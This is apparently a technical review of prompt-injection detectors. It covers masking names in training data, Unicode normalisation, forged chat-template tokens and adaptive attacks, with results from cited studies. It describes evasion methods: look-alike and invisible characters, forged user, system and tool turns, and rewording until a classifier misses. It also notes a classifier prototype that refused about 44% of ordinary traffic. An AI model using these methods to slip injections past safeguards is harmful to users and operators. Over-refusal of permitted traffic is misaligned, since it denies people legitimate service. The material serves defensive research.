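Whether masking a value is safe depends on whether the value affects the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates the two cases with a pair of probabilities. Let y be the label of a text that contains a feature x_i, and let Y(·) be the label the text would have if only that feature changed.

- Probability of necessity: PN = Pr[ Y(another value) ≠ y ], for texts that have x_i and the label y. It is high if replacing the feature usually changes the label.
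- Probability of sufficiency: PS = Pr[ Y(x_i) = y ], for texts that lack x_i and have a different label. It is high if adding the feature usually produces the label.

In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has a probability of necessity of zero, because the review stays positive whoever made the film. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant, and masking them loses no information about the label. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because it is needed to work out the label but isn't enough to determine it alone. They find that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurts its performance.

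In the invoice example, the attacker's address is necessary, because replacing it with an address drawn at random from the other 999 actions would make the action harmless about 90% of the time. The caterer's name in "read Marta Silva's email" is irrelevant, but a person's name can be necessary in a request to pay someone, so a value's type does not determine whether it is necessary.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that a feature can on its own carry no information about the label and still be informative in combination with others. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a file to Anna, and the agent proposes to send it to Anna or to Tom. If users ask for each of them equally often, neither name alone predicts an attack, but a mismatch between the name in the request and the name in the action does. Numbered placeholders preserve this evidence, because [PERSON_1] followed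 by [PERSON_2] is still a mismatch, whereas replacing every name with [PERSON] removes it.

### Fact verification

Suntwal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in favour of masking. Their classifier reads a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. FEVER has about 145,000 training claims, with evidence from Wikipedia, and the Fake News Challenge is smaller. They trained on one dataset and tested on the other, after converting the training set's labels to match the test set's.

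They compared the original text with four altered versions. One deletes every name and number, and another replaces each with its type. A third adds numbers to the types to show which names in the evidence also occur in the claim, so that "Singapore Airlines" becomes "organization-c1" in both places. The fourth also replaces many ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories of meaning such as "motion". The table gives scores in percent on each test set's official measure.

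| Version of the text | Trained and tested on FEVER | Trained on FEVER, tested on Fake News | Trained on Fake News, tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 48.9 | about 41 |
| Names deleted | 75.3 | 40.2 | 33.3 |
| Type labels | 76.2 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Numbered labels | 82.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Numbered labels, other words also replaced | 75.3 | 46.7 | 51.8 |

The "about 41" is 51.8 minus the paper's largest reported gain, 10.6 points. The paper's table contradicts Suntwal and colleagues' claim that all their masking approaches improve accuracy across datasets. Plain type labels scored lower than the original text in both directions. The version with the 10.6-point gain also scored lower than the original text when the training data came from FEVER. When trained and tested on the Fake News Challenge, it reached only 45.5%, against 65.9% for numbered labels alone.

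Only the numbered labels helped in both directions, by about 5 points in each. These labels hide names but still show when two names match, and this task depends on matches between claim and evidence. The experiment therefore supports masking names while keeping the relations between them, and counts against bare placeholders. The gains come from a network designed in 2016, without the pretraining of a modern encoder, and even the best cross-dataset score is far below the 83% reached by training and testing on the original FEVER text.

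### Relation extraction

Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, tested masks on pretrained encoders and got the opposite result. The task is to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as a person and a birthplace in "Bill was born in Seattle". They compared replacing each name with its type to keeping the name and marking it. A typed marker puts the type beside the name, as in "person Bill" and "city Seattle", with symbols around each pair. The table gives F1 in percent on TACRED, the standard benchmark, for three encoders.

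| What the encoder reads | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type instead of name | 69.6 | 70.6 | 60.9 |
| Name in punctuation marks, no type | 68.7 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| Name and type, in new special tokens | 71.5 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| Name and type, in punctuation and ordinary words | 70.9 | 72.7 | 74.6 |

Names with types did better than masks on every encoder. On the two BERT models, masks did slightly better than names without types, so the type helped those models more than the name did.

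If the models had only memorised names, their advantage should disappear on names absent from the training data. To test this, Zhou and Chen removed every test sentence containing an entity from the training set and reran the comparison on both TACRED and Re-TACRED, a version with corrected labels.

| Encoder | TACRED, masks | TACRED, names and types | Re-TACRED, masks | Re-TACRED, names and types |
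|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.2 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| BERT-large | 75.8 | 77.0 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 91.7 |

Names still helped. Many of the "unseen" names probably appeared in the encoders' pretraining data, and the encoders can use the form of a name even when it did not. Part of RoBERTa's 9-point gap comes from its poor handling of new special tokens. The masks were new tokens, and with typed markers RoBERTa scored 3.6 points lower when the markers were new tokens than when they were punctuation and ordinary words. A developer masking text for a pretrained encoder should therefore also try placeholders made of ordinary words.

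Label errors inflated some of the results. About 6.6% of the labels in TACRED's development and test sets are wrong, and Zhou and Chen suspect that some annotators guessed the relation from the two entities without reading the sentence. Adding types to names improved scores by 3.1 to 3.9 points on the original test set but by only 0.5 to 1.5 on a cleaned one. The advantage of names over masks did not shrink in this way. For the BERT models, it was 3 to 4 points on Re-TACRED, larger than on TACRED.

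These tests show that a classifier can learn something general from names, contrary to an assumption in the argument for masking. They do not directly contradict Suntwal and colleagues, because neither uses sentences from a new source.

### Masking as a measurement

Comparing a classifier's accuracy with and without masks also gives an estimate of how much it relied on names. Borah and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on 42,000 German paragraphs, half of them translations from Spanish. When they replaced names of people, places and organisations with type labels, accuracy fell from 92% to 89%, and Spanish place names disappeared from the list of words that most influenced the classifier's verdicts. When they replaced every word with its part of speech, accuracy was still 78%. Most of the classifier's accuracy therefore came from something other than names.

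The 3-point drop may understate the reliance on names. The name finder caught only 42% of the names in a hand-labelled sample, and fragments of place names such as "alpen" remained among the most influential words. Borah and colleagues had no test set without the link between Spanish places and translation, so they could measure the drop from masking but not whether the masked classifier would do better on data without that link.

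### Language models that read masked text

The losses vary more when a large model reads masked text without retraining. The table gives scores before and after masking from Deußer and colleagues' test of numbered placeholders, for three of their five models on five of the eleven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
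| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional questions) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

RGB alone accounts for more than half of every model's total loss. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B loses about 3 points on average instead of 7, and the weakest model, Teuken-7B, loses almost nothing. Deußer and colleagues conclude that stronger models rely more on specific names. But weaker models also have less to lose, and Teuken-7B scored close to zero on two of the benchmarks before masking.

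The number of names in a question does not predict the loss. RGB averages 79 names per question and MUSR 67, yet MUSR scores hardly changed. This is probably because MUSR's stories are about invented people, whose names only serve to tell the characters apart, and numbered placeholders still do that.

The TruthfulQA results are this study's closest evidence of a spurious correlation. Four of the five models improved on the benchmark with placeholders, and Deußer and colleagues suggest that names trigger false associations memorised in pretraining. Their example does not support this hypothesis. In their list of failures, a model correctly answers which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, but invents a placeholder as the answer when "Europe" is replaced with a numbered location.

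Other failures occurred because the mask removed information the model needed. A model could no longer pick the right description of a solar eclipse when "Earth" and "Sun" were hidden. In another case, with two exchange rates hidden, a model answered that the euro had lost value when it had gained. Telling GPT-4o mini that its input was anonymised made no consistent difference.

### When the placeholder becomes the shortcut

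A classifier can learn to recognise placeholders as strings. Sadani and Kumar trained a recogniser of personal data on 400 documents and tested it on 100 documents with their original names and numbers. It reached an F1 of 0.960 when trained on the original documents, but 0.000 when trained on documents with placeholders, because it had learned to find the placeholders and never marked anything in real text.

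This is an extreme case, since the placeholders were in the exact positions that the recogniser had to identify. A classifier that labels whole texts does not necessarily fail this way. Borah and colleagues' BERT, trained on masked paragraphs, was as accurate on unmasked paragraphs as on masked ones, but its training data still contained many names that the name finder had missed.

An injection detector could still learn a placeholder shortcut from how its training data was collected. Suppose a company contributes 1,000 harmless emails and redacts them for privacy, so that 800 contain [PERSON]. A language model generates the 1,000 attacks, which nobody redacts, and only 20 contain the label. The rule "no placeholder means attack" is then right about 1,780 of the 2,000 texts, or 89%. In use, the company redacts every email before the detector processes it. If an injection arrives at the bottom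 of the caterer's message, with [PERSON] in the greeting, a detector using this rule would classify the email as harmless. The developer can prevent this by running the same value finder over both classes, although the finder may miss more values in one class than in the other.

A simple check is to train a classifier that sees only the types and counts of the placeholders in each text. If it beats guessing, the placeholders carry information about the label, and the developer has to decide whether they will still predict the label in use. Borah and colleagues propose a similar baseline for topics. They automatically sorted their paragraphs into topics and predicted each paragraph's label as the majority label of its topic, which was right up to 62% of the time. They recommend treating 62% rather than 50% as the score a classifier has to beat.

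### Between raw values and bare placeholders

Developers have several options that keep more information than [EMAIL] and less than a raw address.

In the derivation's terms, typed markers turn x into the pair (x, f(x)), which loses no information, so the best achievable error stays the same. Rimanic and colleagues call such a transformation safe, but it is safe only with respect to the best achievable error. A detector that can read the 20 invented addresses can still memorise them, so typed markers help a classifier generalise across types but don't stop it from using the shortcut.

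Realistic substitutes, such as fake names, no longer correlate with either label if the developer draws them at random, and the text still looks ordinary. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who built CuratorKIT, a library for preparing training data, chose consistent fake names over [PERSON] because they think placeholders damage a document's structure. By default, the library leaves dates alone, since the date in a contract carries meaning. Both choices rest on stated reasons rather than test results.

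Sadani and Kumar trained a recogniser on text with random fake values substituted for the personal data. It reached an F1 of 0.656, much better than with placeholders and much worse than with the originals. It was nearly always right when it marked something, but it found only about half of the personal data. Fakes from a small language model looked more natural but worked less well, with an F1 of 0.346 on a smaller training set, against 0.506 for the random ones. The language model had used only 10 different names for 274 mentions, while the random generator had used 31, so variety seems to matter more than realism for breaking a shortcut.

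Substitutes have a practical advantage if the developer uses them only in training. The deployed classifier then reads the original text, so no value finder has to run on each message and risk making mistakes. But a random substitute hides a necessary value as thoroughly as a placeholder does. If a fake address replaces the attacker's, the training example is still labeled "attack" but no longer contains the reason for that label.

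The remaining option is to replace the value with the attribute that matters for security. For an address, that could be whether its domain belongs to the organisation, or whether the user has written to it before. Suppose that, in the invoice example, 95 of the 100 attacks and 45 of the 900 harmless actions go to an outside domain. The table compares the best possible rule for each form of the address.

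| What the classifier reads | Errors in 1,000 actions | Attacks caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full address, with or without a typed marker | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| [EMAIL] or a random fake address | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| [EMAIL, outside domain] or [EMAIL, own domain] | 50 | 95 | 45 |

The attribute recovers most of what the placeholder lost, and it gives the classifier no addresses to memorise. The program should determine the attribute by comparing the address with the organisation's own records, so that it does not depend on the surrounding text. The attribute does not help with the 5 attacks that go to an address inside the organisation, such as an account that an attacker has taken over. The developer also has to know in advance which attribute matters.

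### What is known about injection detectors

No published experiment appears to compare injection detectors trained with and without placeholders, so the evidence for and against them comes from other tasks. Fact verification and relation extraction depend on who did what to whom, but names may matter less to a detector that looks for instructions addressed to an AI system. If so, masking names would remove less useful information, though the detector would also be less likely to use names as a shortcut.

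Most of the shortcuts that researchers have found in detectors involve features other than values, such as trigger words, the style of a data source and the shape of the input. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) adds some that arise in agents. A probe that monitors an agent usually trains on runs that contain an injection, with other moments from the same runs as its harmless examples. The probe can learn to tell those moments from the attack by when they occur, how much text the agent has just read or how that text is formatted. A held-out test does not expose these shortcuts, because the test runs share them. Masking every name and address would not remove them either. The paper changes the harmless examples instead of the input. It uses runs without any attack to remove the position clue, and harmless texts formatted like injections to remove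 the formatting clue.

A direct test of masking would train separate versions of the same detector on raw text, numbered placeholders, random substitutes and security attributes, then score each version on datasets left out of training. It would need to report results separately for attacks that can be detected only from a value, because averaging them with attacks that have obvious wording would hide the loss in the invoice example.

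## Normalising characters, encodings and delimiters

Placeholder substitution removes differences between values. Other normalisation steps remove differences that a person may not be able to see. Unicode, the standard nearly all software uses to represent text, gives each character a number called a code point. It often allows more than one sequence of code points for the same visible text. For example, "café" can end in the single character é or in a plain e followed by a combining accent. The first version has four code points and the second has five, so a program that compares the code points treats the two versions as different words.

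A tokeniser, the program that splits a text into tokens, works from the stored characters, not from what the screen shows. If the "a" in "tasting" is the Cyrillic letter а, which most fonts draw exactly like the Latin one, a word-count model ignores the word as unknown, and an encoder receives a few unfamiliar fragments in place of the usual word. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokenisers of three common encoders all break up words with substituted letters in this way.

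*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 language models trained with the same architecture and mix of training data but different tokenisers. The models answered simple questions, first in plain text and then in altered text that a person could still read. They lost 53% of their accuracy on average when the text used decorative Unicode letters. One model lost only 11%, because its tokeniser, taken from an older model called XGLM, first converts decorative letters to plain ones. Size did not help much. Versions of one model with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% across all the alterations.

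### What the standard forms repair

Unicode defines standard forms that make equivalent strings identical. NFC (Normalization Form C) merges sequences that stand for the same character, so an e followed by a combining accent becomes the single character é. NFKC does the same and also replaces characters that differ in style or layout with plain equivalents, so the joined letter ﬁ becomes f and i. Unlike NFC, NFKC may change what a reader sees. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for restricted fields such as identifiers.

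Neither form changes look-alike letters from different alphabets, because Unicode treats them as different letters. Neither removes zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen.

| Difference | Example | NFC repairs it | NFKC repairs it | Other repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent stored separately | é as one or two code points | yes | yes | none needed |
| Styled or joined characters | ﬁ and fi | no | yes | none needed |
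| Look-alike letters | Latin a and Cyrillic а | no | no | a table of look-alikes |
| Invisible characters | zero-width space | no | no | removal |
| Repeated spaces | two spaces for one | no | no | collapsing |
| Encoded text | %20 for a space in a web address | no | no | decoding |
| Different wording | "reply" and "respond" | no | no | none |

Descriptions of defences sometimes blur the distinction between NFKC and other normalisation steps. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections in web content, describes its normalisation as NFKC that removes zero-width characters and common look-alikes, which NFKC alone does not do. In its tests, normalisation reduced attack success less than sanitising documents on arrival did, but it added under 0.5% to the system's response time, compared with 3.1% for sanitising.

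Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured the effect of each repair on nine detectors of AI-written text. They altered human and machine documents in the same ways and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human documents. Adding invisible characters made one detector flag 98.5% of the human documents, and removing them brought the rate back to 1.0%. Collapsing repeated spaces restored detection to between 90% and 100% of its original level. The cleaning did not help against synonyms, because the altered text consists of ordinary words. These detectors look for machine authorship rather than injections, but the results show that invisible characters can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks.

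### The order of the steps

The steps interact, so a defensive pipeline needs a fixed order. The following one combines recommendations from several sources.

1. Keep the original text and log every change. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned version and raising an alert if cleaning removed control characters.
2. Decode whatever the document format encodes, such as HTML entities. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which protects AI agents that make payments, handles HTML entities and look-alikes but needs a separate decoding step for some other encodings.
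3. Remove control characters and invisible characters, except where a language or an emoji needs them.
4. Apply NFC. It should follow the removal step because an invisible character between a letter and its accent stops NFC from merging them.
5. Replace look-alike letters, using a short table and only inside words that otherwise belong to one alphabet.
6. Neutralise typed delimiters. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, marks any line that starts with a role label such as "system:" as user content. It does so after removing invisible characters, because the rule has to match the label's exact spelling.
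7. Split or shorten the text to fit the classifier's length limit, since cleaning can change the number of tokens.
8. Give the classifier the result, and give the model exactly the same text.

Replacing look-alike characters is the step most likely to do damage. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters, but paultendo notes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the list is meant for spotting suspicious names, not for rewriting text. The list and NFKC also map 31 characters differently, so the result depends on which step runs first. For example, NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into an s, while the list maps it to f, which it more closely resembles.

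Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 look-alike characters with the 1,861 entries in the full list that map to basic Latin characters. The short table rewrote 3% of unaltered documents and raised false alarms for none of the nine detectors. The full list rewrote 15% and raised false alarms for four. It also removed more of the substituted letters, but detection recovered no better. Detection returned to between 80% and 105% of its original level with the full list, and to between 86% and 104% with the short table.

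### The same text for the classifier and the model

If the classifier labels a normalised copy of the text harmless and the model then receives the original, the classifier has not checked the text that the model processes. The classifier may also read other versions, such as a decoded copy, but one of its inputs must be the exact text that the model will receive.

Normalisation can cause a mismatch even when a request is harmless. Suppose a user copies a line from her caterer's price list and writes "Please pay the deposit of 40² euros", where the raised 2 refers to a footnote about refunds. NFC leaves the line unchanged, but NFKC turns it into "402 euros". The assistant's model proposes a payment, and an action classifier compares it with the request. Assume that both recognise the footnote mark when the 2 is still raised.

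| Text the model receives | Text the classifier receives | Proposed payment | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | NFC | 40 euros | allow |
| NFC | NFKC | 40 euros | block, because it reads 402 |
| NFKC | NFC | 402 euros | block, because it reads 40 |
| NFKC | NFKC | 402 euros | allow |

In the second row, the mismatch blocks a correct payment. In the fourth, the texts match, but the assistant overpays by 362 euros. Giving the classifier and the assistant identical input ensures that the classifier checks the right text, but the normalisation must also preserve the meaning.

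Mismatches can also come from parts of the system that the developer did not write. The XGLM tokeniser applies NFKC by default and many others do not, so a detector and a model can receive the same string but process different text. If a developer forgets to split a long email, the encoder also processes less of it than the model does. Joining strings can undo normalisation too, because two strings that are each in NFC may not be in NFC when combined. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing that the tokenisers of the safety classifier and the production model treat invisible and look-alike characters the same way.

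### Normalising the training data

A developer can normalise the training data, the text the classifier receives in use, or both. Mady and colleagues tested all the combinations for detecting AI-written text. They fine-tuned a large version of DeBERTa on 1,549,358 English texts, half written by humans and half by machines. About a third came from RAID, a benchmark that contains each text unaltered and in eleven altered versions, using changes such as paraphrasing, misspelling or character substitution.

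They trained eight detectors, which differed in whether the training text was normalised, whether the test text was normalised, and whether the detector also received 30 hand-made measurements of style. They then submitted all eight to RAID's official test, which has 672,000 texts with hidden labels. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1% for the four detectors without the style measurements.

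| Training text | Test text | Recall, all texts | Recall, unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |

Normalising the training data removed useful examples. It made texts with substituted letters, invisible characters or extra spaces identical to their unaltered originals, so the routine removal of duplicates deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%. A detector trained on the remaining texts, which had no such alterations, was tested on text that had not been normalised. It caught 11.05% of the texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw data instead raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and also normalising the test text raised both to 96.98%.

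Only those two of the twelve versions showed a gain. On two other benchmarks, which contain no such characters, the four detectors had average accuracies between 93.1% and 93.6%, so normalising the test text neither helped nor hurt.

The evidence for normalising the incoming text is stronger than that for leaving the training data raw. Normalising the test text raised recall by 15.0 points for the detector trained on normalised data. Training on raw instead of normalised data raised recall by only 2.1 points when the test text was normalised, or 7.3 with the style measurements. Each detector is a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 10.7 points. The detectors trained on normalised data also had about 35% fewer RAID texts and did slightly worse even on unaltered texts, so the amount of training data may explain part of the difference.

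Some of this probably applies to injection detectors. Many of them are also DeBERTa models, and unusual characters fragment words whatever the classifier is meant to detect. Mady and colleagues found the same two weaknesses in a detector that uses a different tokeniser and was not trained on labelled examples. Shire and Kim's detectors had high recall on obfuscated attacks after training on similar alterations, which also fits the finding that raw examples help.

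The training data for injection detectors may differ from RAID. RAID contains altered versions of both its human and its machine-written texts, so odd characters are weak evidence of the label. Collections of injections may contain odd characters almost only in the attacks. A detector trained on such data could learn to flag any text that contains them, and it would lose that clue once the developer normalised the incoming text. Unlike a detector of machine-written text, an injection detector also passes its text to a model that may act on it. A developer who normalises only the detector's copy could reproduce Mady and colleagues' gain in recall and still leave the model exposed to the original text, which the detector never processed. A test on injections would have to include harmless texts with the same odd characters and measure how often the detector flags them.

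### Delimiters and reserved tokens

Two programs can treat identical characters differently if some of those characters have a special meaning for only one of them. Before an LLM processes a conversation, a program called a chat template joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the tool results into one sequence, with reserved tokens marking where each turn begins and who wrote it. Each reserved token also has a written form, which is public for open-weight models because anyone can download their files. An ordinary tokeniser converts the written form into the reserved token wherever it occurs, even in the body of an email, so an outsider who types it there can make the rest of the email look to the model like a new turn from the user. A detector with a different tokeniser treats the same characters as plain text.

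Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited the tokenisers of 256 widely downloaded chat models and found that text in a user message could produce a reserved token in all of them. Developers can switch on an option that splits such strings into ordinary tokens, but 56.6% of the tokenisers remained vulnerable with it on. The option covers only tokens that the model's publisher has registered as special, and many publishers don't register the markers that agents depend on for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

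Yang and colleagues' defence uses separate routes for the template and for everyone else's text.

1. Make a copy of the tokeniser and empty the table that links written forms to reserved tokens. This copy still splits ordinary text in the same way, but no string can produce a reserved token.
2. Fill in the chat template with a stand-in for each message, and convert the markers that the template itself wrote directly into reserved tokens.
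3. Send everything else, including the messages, through the copy.

This approach leaves messages unaltered and does not depend on a list of forbidden strings. Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary tokenisation and three ways of altering the messages, two of which appear below. They tested five models on 296 ordinary tasks, to which they added an instruction to output a code word. The delimiter test checks whether a model can copy, count or edit markers in a block of text such as a log file.

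| | No defence | Delete markers | Replace with placeholders | Separate tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary tasks | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy, delimiter test | 8.5% | 2.2% | 23.0% | 59.9% |
| Attack success, plain injection | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Attack success, forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 92.8% |
| Attack success, forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 68.0% |
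| Attack success, forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

The defence prevents forged reserved tokens, but it does not stop a model from treating text that resembles a boundary as a real one. Forged user turns still succeeded 92.8% of the time, and deleting the markers worked better against them. Forged system turns became more successful because the instruction was now inside the live user turn instead of a separate one. The large improvement on forged tool results comes from Qwen-3.8-27B, one of the two models that could be tested, where attack success fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. The other model almost never complied even without the defence.

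The separate tokeniser helped more when the developer's instructions also told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that instruction alone cut the success rate of plain injections to 4.1%, but forged turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Adding the separate tokeniser lowered the forged-turn rate to 50.0%. On Ministral-3-8B, it lowered that rate from 99.0% to 23.3%, though deleting the markers lowered it to 0.7%. On gpt-oss-20b, neither the instruction nor the tokeniser made a difference. Yang and colleagues describe the tokeniser as having no downside, which holds for ordinary tasks but overlooks the rise in successful system-turn forgeries. A language model used as a detector needs the same protection, because untrusted text could otherwise appear to end the passage the model has to judge.

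### What cleaning destroys

Cleaning that is harmless for English prose can damage other text. One stage of Mady and colleagues' pipeline removes accents, which turns the Italian "è" (is) into "e" (and). They tested only English and leave open whether the method works for other scripts. In Altıntaş and colleagues' tests, changes to accents and similar marks reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 44% in the non-English languages. Those changes included added and wrong marks as well as missing ones, so the figure only roughly indicates how much removing marks would reduce accuracy. A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would corrupt ordinary Russian words unless the program first checks the alphabet of the whole word.

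Invisible characters often have a purpose. Persian spelling uses one to separate parts of a word, and many emoji consist of several characters linked by a zero-width joiner. Di Cristofaro (2025) explains in *Data interference* that the face with spiral eyes is a face with crossed-out eyes joined to a dizzy symbol. If a program deletes the joiner, the reader sees two emoji instead of one.

NFC and NFKC leave most code unchanged because it contains only basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. However, collapsing spaces breaks programs in languages such as Python, where indentation is part of the syntax, and deleting chat-template markers ruins any file that documents them. Rules that look for suspicious patterns can also flag harmless text. On 50 varied synthetic samples, the false alarms of the scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* were concentrated in Hebrew policy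 text, code blocks that mention payments and tutorials with numbered steps.

Cleaning also discards evidence, because unusual characters can be a sign of an attack. *Broken-Token* (2025) detects disguised text by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. Disguised words break into more, shorter tokens than ordinary words, which lowers the ratio. A developer can keep this signal by computing the ratio on the raw text and giving it to the detector as an extra input. Any threshold on the ratio would need testing on each language the system serves, because tokenisers also split languages that were rare in their training data into shorter pieces, and an honest message in one of them could look like a disguised one in English.

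## Input phrased by an adversary to be misread

Normalisation can undo odd characters, but an attacker can also write an injection in ordinary words chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. The request to forward ten invoices can be worded in thousands of ways that have the same effect on the assistant, and the attacker needs only one that the classifier labels harmless. An adaptive attacker searches for it by trying a wording, observing the classifier's response and revising the text.

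### Average error and worst-case error

The expected error R_Q(f) is an average over random texts from Q, the distribution that the classifier f meets in use. An attacker does not draw at random. Let A(x) be the set of texts that an attacker could send instead of x with the same effect, including x itself. For a harmless text, A(x) contains only x, because nobody is rewording it to get it blocked. The worst-case error is

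R_worst(f) = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ], with (x, y) drawn from Q

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of cases in which at least one available wording gets the wrong label. It cannot be smaller than R_Q(f), because the original wording is always available.

One detector can miss fewer wordings than another but let through more of the attackers' goals. Suppose attackers have 100 goals and can word each in 1,000 ways. Detector A misses one wording of every goal, and detector B misses every wording of five goals. A misses 0.1% of wordings and B misses 5%, but attackers who find the missed wordings can get all 100 goals past A and only five past B.

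| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average false negative rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Worst-case false negative rate | 100% | 5% |

An attacker with time to try every wording achieves all 100 goals against A and five against B, even though A looks fifty times better than B on a random sample of attacks.

A classifier can do well on shifted data and badly against an attacker because an attacker keeps searching until they find an input the classifier gets wrong, however rare such inputs are. A new email format or group of customers arises independently of the classifier's mistakes, so rare mistakes stay rare. Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes the source of the texts but still scores only the texts that the held-out dataset happens to contain.

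A classifier can withstand attack and still perform badly on harmless text, because an attacker trying to get text past it doesn't test for false alarms. A detector that flags everything has a worst-case false negative rate of zero, but it wrongly flags all harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a less extreme case, a prototype that withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attack by paid testers but refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

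### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

Many evaluations run a defence against a fixed list of attacks. This estimates its average error on wordings that people wrote without seeing how it responds, and the developer may have trained it on the same public collections of attacks. Although a poor score shows that the defence is weak, a good score doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who keeps rewording the input until something gets through.

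*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The adaptive attacks revised the injection based on the agent's observed behaviour, without access to its internals. The defences that scored best on the fixed attacks, including PIGuard (a detector first released as InjecGuard) and Meta SecAlign, had attack success rates of up to 50.0% under the adaptive attacks.

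Designers of defences often don't test them against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found several defences whose designers had tried only a few known attacks or no adaptive ones, and it recommends that designers make their best effort to adapt attacks to their own defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and defeated all of them.

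Finding an input that gets past a classifier can still take many attempts. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to get injections past the defences of an email assistant. On average, teams made 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against an LLM judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. An attacker who can automate the submissions may still be able to make 506 attempts with little effort.

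### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a defence that stops 99.9% of single attempts would fail against about one in ten attackers who try 100 times (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%).

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports how often prompt injections succeeded against an LLM, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than how often a classifier missed them. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate was roughly 0.1% for single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% rate would give about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100. The measured rate is lower, even though an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and should do better than that.

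The likely explanation is that attempts against the same target tend to fail together, because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1.25% of the time in 8% of the test cases and never in the rest. The average over all cases is 0.1% per attempt, but the rate after 100 attempts is

0.08 × (1 − 0.9875^100) ≈ 5.7%

This rate would never exceed 8%, however long the attacker continued, whereas the formula for identical targets approaches 100%. Variation between targets always lowers the rate below what that formula predicts, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more and more slowly as p grows.

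The Opus 4.7 figures alone are not enough to establish this. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean 0.05% to 0.15%, and independent attempts would then give between 4.9% and 13.9%, which includes the measured value. Figures for other versions of Claude are clearer. The Decoder reported Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives later ones for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The tests differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the models.

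| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
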